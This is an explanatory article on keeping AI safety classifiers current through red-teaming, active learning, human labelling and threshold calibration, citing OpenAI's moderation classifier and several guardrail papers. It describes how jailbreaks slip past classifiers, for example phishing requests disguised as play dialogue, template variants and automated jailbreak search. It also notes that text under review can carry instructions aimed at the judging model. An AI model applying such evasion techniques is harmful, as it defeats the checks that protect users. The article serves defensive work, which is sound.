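# Active learning and human labelling for keeping safety classifiers current with red-team data

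## How labelled attacks keep a safety classifier up to date

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels users' messages to an AI system, or the system's answers, as harmful or harmless. It usually runs beside the model that writes the answers and is far smaller. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and if the score passes a chosen threshold, the system blocks the text or sends it to a person for review.

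Keeping the classifier separate from the language model lets a team update it often. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a frontier language model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals can lag months behind the newest attacks. A team can retrain a small classifier every week if it has new examples with correct labels. These examples come from ordinary use and from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful content past a system, and there are too many for people to read. Teams usually handle this with active learning, in which the current classifier helps pick the examples that people label next, the team retrains it on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

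### Why classifiers go out of date

A classifier learns from the attacks that existed when it was trained. To test how well one detects later attacks, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The ordinary requests came from real users, but the researchers partly reconstructed the mix of attacks, drawing most of them from archived pages of a jailbreak-sharing site according to how many votes each had collected. They also left out attacks generated by programs and attacks spread over several turns. The finding that misses increase over time is therefore more likely to hold in 2026 than the exact rate.

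In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, a paper on the guardrail that the security company Sangfor sells, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two ways that new threats get past a classifier. A user may rewrite a familiar harmful request in a style unlike anything in the training data. Or the request may involve a kind of harm that the training data didn't cover, such as gambling, even though it reads like any other message. Software that looks for strange text may detect the odd style but will probably miss the gambling.

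A change of policy causes a different problem, because it makes old labels wrong. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the system that screens Uber's AI assistants. They tried a classifier fine-tuned on examples, which did well on the assistants in its training data but worse once the boundary of permitted requests moved. Uber settled on a language model that is given the policy as text, so the policy can be updated by editing the text. The test data include 180 mixed messages, each combining a legitimate request with a disallowed one, and the system blocked 92.2% of them. With the same predictions, the system wrongly blocks 3.6% of permitted traffic in the test if the policy forbids mixed messages and 17.1% if it allows them.

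### What a label refers to

"Harmful" can describe a prompt, a response or the whole exchange. If a user asks for a phishing email and the assistant refuses, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless. A team that counts successful attacks will label the exchange harmless, while a team that looks for abusive accounts will label it harmful. Training data that mix the two conventions give the classifier conflicting labels for the same kind of exchange.

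Refusal needs its own label because a harm label cannot distinguish a helpful answer from a needless refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, that is, to stop a running program. Explaining how to do it and refusing because of the word "kill" are both harmless responses, so they would get the same harm label.

Red-teamers often also record whether the attack worked, which depends on both the prompt and the target model. The same prompt may fail next month because the developer has updated the target, even though the request inside it is just as harmful. In practice, harmful requests often fail to produce harmful answers. Of the jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues' regularly retrained detector missed, 43% had produced no harmful answer. Whether to count those misses as errors is a policy choice. Piet and colleagues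 let their detector label failed attempts either way, since its purpose is to block attacks that succeed. A team that wants warning of an attack before somebody perfects it would count them as errors.

### How red-team data differ from traffic

Attackers drop approaches that the classifier catches and make more use of those that get through, so their examples show where the classifier is weak but not how often users try the same things.

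Many attacks are also variants of one another. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' collection come from only 76 templates, each combined with many different harmful requests. If a team splits such data at random, copies of one template end up in both the training set and the test set, and a high score may only mean that the classifier has memorised the template. Pal and colleagues therefore keep near-duplicates, related conversations and all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split.

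Collected data can also contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic. Roughly one item in six in Piet and colleagues' collection is a jailbreak. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. A classifier trained on data enriched with harmful examples tends to score real traffic too high unless the team corrects the scores.

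The main thing missing from red-team data is harmless text in the same style as the attacks. If every stage dialogue in the training set hides an attack, the classifier may learn to treat stage dialogue itself as harmful and flag playwrights' harmless requests. Rao and colleagues therefore rewrote harmless requests in attack form, and one part of their training data contains 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless prompts in that form. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) instead marks a prompt unsafe whenever it detects an attack strategy, whatever its other outputs. That rule is defensible too, because an honest user has little reason to use a jailbreak. But the two rules give opposite labels to the same harmless request in attack form, so a team that pools public datasets without checking them will train on contradictory labels.

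### Collecting and choosing examples

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a writing assistant whose classifier blocks prompts that score above 0.8. One week, its red-teamers discover that requests for phishing messages get through when the user presents them as lines for a play.

The company collects 2,000 prompts from the red-teamers, 300 complaints from users, and 100,000 prompts from that week's traffic, with personal details masked. The complaints are useful, but *LiSA* (2026), a paper on adapting guardrails after release, treats user corrections as sparse, irregular and possibly wrong. Software then removes exact copies and finds near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. This reduces the 2,000 red-team prompts to 350 distinct texts in 40 clusters, and the company reserves ten whole clusters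 for testing.

A budget of 1,500 labels will leave most of the pool, the unlabelled examples available to choose from, unread. MIT's lecture on active learning, *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, describes the standard loop: score every example in the pool with the current model, rank the examples by how much a label would probably help, label the top ones, retrain, and repeat. Active learning methods differ in the rule they use to rank the examples.

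Uncertainty sampling selects the examples the classifier is least sure about. If p is the classifier's score, these are the examples with the smallest |p − 0.5| or, equivalently, the largest entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). If the threshold is 0.8, distance from 0.8 may be more useful. In MIT's one-dimensional illustration, uncertainty sampling finds the boundary between two classes with about 6 labels, while random sampling needs close to 100. Real text is not one-dimensional, and people disagree most about the cases near the boundary, so savings that large can't be relied on.

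A related method trains several models, for instance on different random parts of the data, and picks the examples on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement is the variance of their scores, which is the average of (p_k − m)² over the models, where p_k is one model's score and m is the mean. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same mean as three scores of 0.5, but their variance is about 0.11 instead of 0. The wide spread suggests that the models have not learned to classify this kind of text, while three scores of 0.5 suggest a borderline case.

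Both rules can fill a batch with near-copies, because similar texts get similar scores. Diversity sampling prevents that. The simplest version clusters the pool and takes a few examples from each cluster. Another, greedy k-centres, repeatedly picks the example whose embedding is farthest from its nearest neighbour among the examples already chosen.

These steps may still miss the play trick in the company's traffic. The old classifier is confidently wrong about those prompts, scoring them around 0.05, so uncertainty sampling skips them. This is why the red-teamers' examples matter, and why the company also spends part of the budget on randomly chosen traffic. It ends up with 500 uncertain prompts, 150 high-scoring ones, the 350 red-team texts and 500 random ones.

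### Labelling and checking the labels

Two labellers judge each item against the written policy without seeing the classifier's score. In the audit, a more experienced person settles their disagreements and relabels a sample of the items on which they agreed, since two people can share a misunderstanding.

How well should the two labellers agree? The obvious measure, the share of items with matching labels, flatters everyone when harm is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

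κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. For example, two labellers might both call 1 of 100 prompts from the random slice harmful and 91 harmless. They disagree on the other 8, and each calls 4 of those harmful. Raw agreement is 92%. Each labeller has called 5 prompts harmful and 95 harmless, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Nearly all of the agreement comes from uncontroversial prompts, and the labellers agree on only one of the nine prompts that at least one of them called harmful.

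Now suppose the same pair labels 100 red-team items. They agree that 46 are harmful and 46 are harmless, and they again disagree on 8, with each labeller marking 4 of those as harmful. Raw agreement is still 92%, but chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. Kappa can therefore drop when a team moves from red-team data to traffic, even if its labellers are just as careful, because the share of harmful items has changed.

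In practice, agreement between labellers is moderate. Three people labelled each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in the *WildGuard* test set. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. People find it easier to say whether a model refused than whether its answer was harmful. Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label training data, and checked 500 of those items against a vote of human labellers. GPT-4 matched the vote on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. These raw percentages don't correct for chance agreement, but response harm scores lowest on both measures, which should concern a team whose classifier screens responses.

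A classifier can sometimes stay current by labelling its own new data, without human labellers. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels, and it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with true labels for all the data gave the same result, while a detector that was never updated caught 95.8%. Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly and a month of human labels had given the detector a good start. With only one week of human labels, it did slightly worse than not updating at all (97.5% against 98.0%, at a false-positive rate of 1%). When the researchers tried two automated attack methods that were not in the collection, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had drawn harmful answers. The play trick, with its scores of 0.05, is closer to this last case. The company's classifier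 would label those prompts harmless, and retraining on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

### Training and setting the threshold

The company adds the new labels, apart from the reserved test clusters, to its old training data and retrains. Training on the new examples alone would take less compute, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new threat lowers accuracy on old ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes avoiding this trade-off by training a separate small expert for each new threat, leaving the other experts unchanged and updating only the component that sends inputs to them. Ming and colleagues instead start each round from the same base model and train on all the data they have kept, which is practical for a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters.

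To choose a threshold, the company then counts four outcomes on labelled data that it kept out of training. True positives (TP) are harmful items that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are harmful items that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it lets through. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of 200 harmful prompts and 2 of 200 harmless ones. The table compares the resulting measures with those the same classifier would achieve on 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

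| Measure | Formula | Half harmful | 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 94% | 15% |

In real traffic, eleven of every twelve flags would be false alarms. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test set is harmful.

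The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. Lowering the classifier's threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under it, at most 1, summarizes performance across all thresholds. A classifier that scores at random gets an area about equal to the share of harmful items, so 0.4 is a poor result on a balanced test but an excellent one on raw traffic, where harmful items are rare.

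An update can make a classifier's threshold inaccurate even when the ranking of examples barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model but left the probe and its threshold unchanged. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Ranking quality (the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one) changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main cases, so checking ranking alone would have missed the problem. The same problem can occur when a text classifier is retrained, because raising every score by the same amount preserves the ranking but can push harmless prompts over the threshold.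 Shire and Kim rescored stored harmless prompts and adjusted the threshold, which required no new labels and returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine cases of their first phase.

If people are going to read the scores as probabilities, the company also checks calibration, the match between scores and frequencies. It sorts the test items into bins by score and computes the expected calibration error:

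ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |h − s|

where n is the number of items in the bin, N the total, h the share of the bin that is harmful and s its average score. Say 900 prompts score about 0.02 and 18 of them are harmful, a perfect match. Another 100 score about 0.8 and only 60 are harmful, a gap of 0.2. The error is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which looks excellent. But the whole of it sits next to the threshold, where the company makes its decisions, and the mass of easy harmless prompts has diluted it.

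### Testing, release and monitoring

Before release, the company tests the new classifier on the ten reserved clusters of play prompts, on attacks from earlier rounds, on harmless plays, and on a random sample of traffic. Checking old threats along with new ones has become normal. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a guardrail updated on successive waves of attacks kept an F1 of 85% to 86% on familiar prompts. Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and drops by at most 5 points on any earlier one. The rule compares each version only with the one before it, so in principle the F1 on an old threat could fall 4 points every round without blocking a release. In the six rounds that Ming and colleagues published, however, scores on earlier threats ended within a point of where they started.

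Uber releases a new policy in stages. The policy first runs in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic but blocks nothing, and then makes real decisions on a limited share of traffic. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the previous version. Suppose that in shadow mode the writing assistant's new classifier would block 0.9% of prompts, while the old one blocks 0.4%. The extra blocks may be phishing that the old classifier missed, or harmless dialogue blocked by mistake. Pal and colleagues insist that block rates and disagreements between versions are not error rates. A stronger model judges sampled conversations without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Independent reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and check a sample of those where they agree.

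After release, the red-teamers attack the new version, and the attacks that get past it start the next round. The company also keeps labelling a random sample of traffic, because only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how much harm the classifier misses. This estimate takes many labels. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the company's 500 random labels contain on average half a harmful prompt.

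## OpenAI's moderation classifier and the search for rare harmful text

OpenAI's Moderation endpoint lets developers check a text for harmful content. Markov and colleagues described its classifier in 2022, giving as much space to finding and labelling the training data as to the model. The model is a small GPT with eight output heads, each of which scores a text for one category. Five categories are broad: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three cover the most severe cases, namely sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

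Some kinds of harmful text were so rare in OpenAI's traffic that labelling prompts at random would have wasted nearly all of the labellers' time. Hateful threats appeared in only 0.017% of the sampled user prompts, and self-harm in 0.04%. To find 100 hateful threats in a random sample, labellers would have had to read almost 600,000 prompts.

Public datasets didn't resemble OpenAI's traffic. They mostly held short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while OpenAI's customers sent much longer ones that often included worked examples for the model to imitate. A classifier that the team trained on about 90,000 public texts reached an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic.

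The team had trouble finding any public data for self-harm and graphic violence, so it had GPT-3 write the first examples from templates with randomly filled slots, such as the narrator, the type of text and a required word. The team labelled these texts and used them to train both the first version of the classifier and the people who would label the real traffic.

### Choosing what to label

Each round began with a large random sample of production traffic, with personal details masked. The latest classifier scored every text, and three methods then selected texts for labelling in parallel. The first picked texts at random, so that part of the labelled data kept the same mix as the traffic. The second picked at random among texts that scored above a threshold in some category and were therefore likely to be harmful. The third, uncertainty sampling, picked texts with scores near 0.5, the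 boundary used for every category. Only the first method could find a new kind of threat that the classifier scored near 0.

Markov and colleagues then pooled the texts chosen by the three methods and used metadata to even them out, with weights proportional to the square root of the number of texts in each group. They don't say what the metadata recorded. If it was the customer's application, and one application had 10,000 texts in the pool while another had 100, their weights would be 100 and 10, so the larger application would supply ten times as many texts as the smaller one instead of a hundred times. The team also changed the balance between the three methods over time, depending on which categories most needed improvement.

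The team compared the mixture with random sampling by running the same training procedure once with each. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and the team chose about 2,000 of them to label and add to the training set. The team evaluated both runs on a separate set of about 5,500 production texts.

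About 40% of the texts that the mixture selected were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The gap was large in every category:

| Category | Random sampling | Mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
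| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

The highest ratio, 22 for hateful threats, is the least reliable. If the percentages describe the 6,000 or so texts that each method chose over three rounds, the random sample contained about two hateful threats, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio to roughly 13 or 40. The ratio for sexual content is more reliable because, on the same assumption, the random sample contained about 90 such texts.

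After three rounds, the run that used the mixture had improved more than the random run in all eight categories. Finding more harmful text doesn't guarantee such a gain, since the classifier may already recognise the extra examples. Markov and colleagues put the improvement at up to tenfold for rare categories. If they mean the area under the precision-recall curve, which can't exceed 1, a tenfold gain requires a starting value of 0.1 or less.

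The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty sampling, because it compares the whole mixture with random sampling. The high-scoring stream alone would have raised the share of harmful texts, since it picks texts that the classifier already scores as harmful. It could also account for much of the improvement, because the starting set came from public data and any harmful production text was probably informative. Separating the effects would take one run per method with the same labelling budget. The team described its strategy as "quite simple", left out diversity sampling because of the computing it required, and planned more rigorous comparisons.

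### Checking the labels

When instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgement, and their inconsistent labels made the categories harder for the classifier to learn. To give labellers clearer rules, the team divided most categories into subcategories, including harmless ones such as sex education and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them.

The team also held regular calibration sessions to align people's judgements with the labelling instructions. Staff reviewed ambiguous texts and texts on which OpenAI's own auditors had disagreed with the outside labellers, then added examples and sharper definitions to the instructions.

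For each category, an auditor relabelled 10 random texts that labellers had marked as harmful and 10 that the classifier had scored above 0.5. The first ten can reveal harmless texts that labellers marked as harmful, and the second ten give an idea of how much harmful text they missed. The team then computed the labellers' F1, treating the auditor's labels as correct. It didn't use raw agreement because that makes labellers look more reliable than they are when harmful text is rare.

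Suppose the auditor confirms 8 of the 10 texts that labellers marked as harmful. Of the 10 high-scoring texts, labellers had marked 6 as harmful, and the auditor agrees with those but marks 3 more. That makes 14 true positives, 2 false positives and 3 false negatives, for an F1 of 85%. Harmless texts on which everyone agrees don't enter the formula, so they can't inflate F1 as they inflate raw agreement. The team also used separate results for each category to decide which labellers to retrain and on what.

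With only 20 texts, though, one changed verdict moves this F1 by about 3 points, so a single audit gives only a rough estimate. The audit also misses harmful texts that labellers marked harmless and the classifier scored below 0.5, because they can't enter either group. New attacks are likely to be among them, so an audit can look good even when the labellers and the model both fail to recognise a kind of harm.

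Some wrong labels still got through, so the team used the classifier to look for them. From time to time it split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and had each model score the other half. The split was needed because a model can memorise a wrong label in its training data and reproduce it. The team flagged every text where the prediction contradicted the existing label. Auditors checked a random portion of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of those had wrong labels, labellers went through all the flagged texts again.

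Suppose the procedure flags 1,000 texts and auditors check 100. If 35 are wrong, labellers redo all 1,000 and can expect to correct about 350. If 25 are wrong, the rule doesn't call for relabelling, and most of the roughly 250 errors may stay in the data. The 30% cut-off is therefore a decision about how much relabelling is worth paying for. The method works best on isolated mistakes. If labellers have misunderstood a rule in the same way throughout the dataset, both models will learn the misunderstanding and their predictions will match the wrong labels.

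All of these checks treat the auditor as right. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and cite research in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counted as hate speech. Settling such disagreements by majority vote can erase the view of the people the speech targets. They also cite work in which models trained on individual labellers' answers did as well as, or better than, models trained on a single merged label. Their own classifier used single labels, which suits a service with one policy to enforce. But a low audit score may then reflect a dispute about the policy, which retraining the labeller won't resolve.

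### Turning red-team findings into training data

A classifier can learn a false pattern from correctly labelled examples if the examples are unbalanced. In one public test set for hate-speech detectors, 17 of the 21 texts containing the phrase "all immigrants" were hateful. A classifier trained on those texts could score the phrase alone as hateful.

The team used a program to search for such shortcuts. It removed words or parts of words from each training text until the classifier's score fell below 0.8, leaving the part that drove the prediction. On average, this cut texts from 722 characters to 16. Using other moderation services and keyword lists, the team estimated that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe. People reviewed the other 3% and found that some predictions depended on punctuation and others on fragments so long that the classifier had probably memorised the whole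 text. The classifier also struggled with deliberate misspellings. The team labelled these leftover fragments and added them to the training data.

That search covers only texts that the team already has, so staff also attacked each new classifier by hand before release. They found two problems. The classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" symbol, probably because many of the hateful examples in its academic training data were tweets. It also reacted to words that can refer to race, giving high scores to both "I hate black people!" and "I hate black cats!" when it should have flagged only the first. An earlier version had labelled the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful with high confidence.

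Adding more hateful sentences would have made the second problem worse, so the team instead built pairs from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", with either a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket as the subject. It labelled the sentences about groups hateful and those about objects harmless, so that neither the insult nor the identity word alone could predict the label. The table shows the effect of adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the team's public data, and then 60,000 labelled production texts. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve on production traffic, averaged over three training runs.

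| Category | Public data | With curated examples | With production labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

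Hate detection rose from 0.417 to 0.551 with the curated examples, and six other categories improved, but graphic violence detection fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Markov and colleagues don't explain the drop. It may have come from the template sentences, which added thousands of texts without any graphic violence, but those texts presumably lacked self-harm too, and the self-harm score rose slightly. A team that tested its patch only on hate speech would have released it without noticing the decline in graphic violence detection.

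The rise in hate detection was measured on general traffic, so it doesn't prove that the patch fixed the fault the red-teamers found. The team gave no before-and-after figures for sentences like the one about black cats. It reported that the bias had diminished, but that the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score and "her" could still raise its sexual-content score.

Labelled traffic improved detection more than a similar quantity of curated examples in almost every category. The 60,000 production texts raised the detection score for hate by another 0.292 and the score for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team designed many of the curated examples to correct one bias. Still, it supports using synthetic text to fix specific faults that red-teamers have found and real traffic for the rest.

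Unlabelled traffic helped too while production labels were scarce. The team tried domain adversarial training, in which a second network, the critic, learns to tell public texts from production texts by looking at the classifier's internal representation of them. The critic tries to maximise the difference

D = |average of c(x) over public texts − average of c(x) over production texts|

where c(x) is its score for text x. The classifier learns to minimise its ordinary classification error plus 0.01 × D, which pushes it towards features that work the same way in both kinds of text. With 100,000 unlabelled production texts, this method raised graphic violence from 0.093 to 0.507 on the training set with curated examples. The classifier had apparently learned something about graphic violence but had failed to apply it to OpenAI's traffic. For hate, the method lowered the score from 0.551 to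 0.476 on the same data, and once the team had production labels it made little difference to most categories.

When several rounds of active learning still produced too few examples of a rare subcategory, the team gave GPT-3 some real ones to imitate and sent the results to labellers, which helped. It then tried generating text without having people label it. It produced twice as many texts as its labelled training set contained and assumed that each was harmful or harmless as the prompt had requested. Adding those texts made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels were the cause, and note that earlier studies with better results had started with only a handful of labelled examples.

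### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier also learns the definitions behind its training labels. Markov and colleagues compared theirs with Perspective, a comment-moderation service from Jigsaw. On texts labelled according to OpenAI's categories, OpenAI's classifier did better wherever the two could be compared. On Jigsaw's own test set, Perspective did better in four of five categories, although OpenAI had trained on about half of Jigsaw's training data. Some of the categories matched only approximately, so neither company's labels fitted the other's definitions exactly. If OpenAI changed its own definitions, its old labels would have the same problem.

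In October 2025 OpenAI released an alternative, the gpt-oss-safeguard models, in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They take a written policy together with the text to be judged, and reason through the policy before giving a verdict. Developers can read this reasoning. A traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. With the new models, a team can change a rule by editing a paragraph of the policy, as Uber does with its guardrail.

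This approach still needs human labelling, but at an earlier stage. OpenAI first developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts under a given policy. This taught the model how to apply policies, so a new policy doesn't require a new training set.

Other developers have moved the same way. According to *Opir* (2026), most current safety classifiers are language models fine-tuned to give verdicts, usually with a policy in the prompt. These models can't necessarily follow every policy, however. Llama Guard, an early example, was trained on a dataset organised around six categories, and *Opir* notes that changing such a model's categories requires either working on the prompt or fine-tuning again. The models tested in *UniGuard* (2026) include two built specifically to detect violations of a given policy, PolicyGuard-4B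 and DynaGuard-8B.

OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better than policy-reading models, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this. The results in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compare the new models only with other language models.

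In OpenAI's hardest test, a model received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The models OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from scored about 32%. These scores are low partly because the test is so strict. If a model judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right for only 48% of texts. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used.

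OpenAI also tested the models on the labelled texts that Markov and colleagues released in 2022. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 82.8% for Safety Reasoner and 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had to adapt one of its current policies for this test, because the rules had changed since people labelled the texts.

*SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents that do professional work, provides an outside test of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. Given a policy that matched the benchmark's definition of an unsafe request, the model beat Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model with fixed categories, by a large margin. This result favours having the model read a policy, but gpt-oss-safeguard is also larger than Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B and reasons before answering, which may also explain some of the difference. General-purpose models prompted to act as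 judges were far more accurate than either. *SafePro* concludes that the guard models lacked the professional knowledge needed to recognise the harm. For instance, a model can't enforce a policy against dangerous engineering advice if it doesn't know which advice is dangerous.

Writing the policy is also hard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which accompanied the March 2026 release of ready-made policies on risks to teenagers, observed that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. The team behind the 2022 classifier worked through the same difficulty in its calibration sessions. A team that relies on a policy-reading model no longer has to explain the rules to people labelling thousands of examples, but it still needs some labelled texts, including red-team attacks, to check whether its wording produces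 the verdicts it intended.

Attackers may also have a new way to influence verdicts, because the text under review can contain instructions to the model judging it. OpenAI tested something similar by checking whether a user's message could make a model break a rule in its system message. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model kept to the rule 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it was based on. These were chat tests, so they don't measure how often an attacker could change a verdict. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important in models it recommends only for internal use, but a model that screens users' messages reads text from attackers even if no user talks to it directly.

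### What OpenAI uses now

Reasoning through a policy for every message is slow and takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning. For biology and self-harm, it limits this use by first running small classifiers like those behind the Moderation endpoint. Safety Reasoner then reviews only the content that the classifiers identify as being about these subjects.

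The small classifiers need high recall because Safety Reasoner can't catch harmful text that they don't pass on to it. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful texts and the second recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. Editing the policy can improve only the second stage's rate. When attackers find a phrasing that the first stage misses, the team still needs labelled examples of it, or at least a lower threshold that sends more traffic to Safety Reasoner, which is expensive to run.

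OpenAI has kept this layered design in 2026 and added to it. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes new classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer midway. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes two further stages in its summary of the card: a fast classifier that flags conversations about cyberattacks or biology, and a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard that decides whether to block the response.

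Red-teaming has changed more since 2022, when Markov and colleagues tested every new version by hand and called this "not a scalable approach". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used programs to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work for many different harmful requests. NeuralTrust reports that the search took more than 700,000 GPU hours. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also retested the jailbreaks from earlier rounds before releasing its next model, Astra, to make sure that its safeguards still covered them. If it covered every category, this kind of regression test would also have caught the 2022 fall in graphic-violence detection.

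Harm in ordinary traffic is still rare enough to be hard to measure. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took anonymised conversations that resembled recent traffic, had the new model generate a new final reply to each, and labelled those replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy before any other safeguard intervened, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.55% of random texts that labellers marked as harassment in 2022, because it covers only the model's answers and the policy may have changed.

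Automatic labelling makes it practical to examine enough outputs for such an estimate, but at these rates even small labelling errors can distort the result substantially. An automatic labeller that wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless outputs would give an estimate of about one violation in 2,000 even if the model had produced no harassment. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to check whether a new model is much worse than the previous one. This is safer than treating them as exact rates, because an error that affects both models equally can't by itself make the new one look worse.

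## Redwood's injury classifier and earlier rounds of human attack

OpenAI's staff attacked each new version of their classifier by hand to look for faults, but most of its training data came from other sources. Other teams have made such attacks a main source of new examples. People write a text, see how the current classifier scores it, and keep trying until they write something harmful that it scores as harmless. The team labels the submitted texts, adds them to the training data and trains a new version, which people attack in the next round.

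This method can find mistakes that uncertainty sampling skips, such as the play trick in the writing-assistant example, because the attackers look for harmful text that gets a low score. But it is slow, since a person may need many minutes to write one example. The examples also depend on who writes them and what the team has asked for.

### Offensive messages and hate speech

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook AI Research applied the method to a classifier of offensive chat messages. They started with a classifier trained on about 115,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. The team collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three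 rounds. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The scores fell because the classifier had improved, not because the workers had become worse at attacking. In the third round, the original classifier would still have passed 83% of the messages they tried, while the latest one passed only 19%.

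The final classifier caught 86% of held-out attacks from the first round, 59% from the second and 50% from the third. A comparison classifier, trained on 3,000 offensive messages that people had written without trying to fool a model, caught 58%, 20% and 8%. Of those messages, 18% contained swearing, compared with 3% of the first-round attacks.

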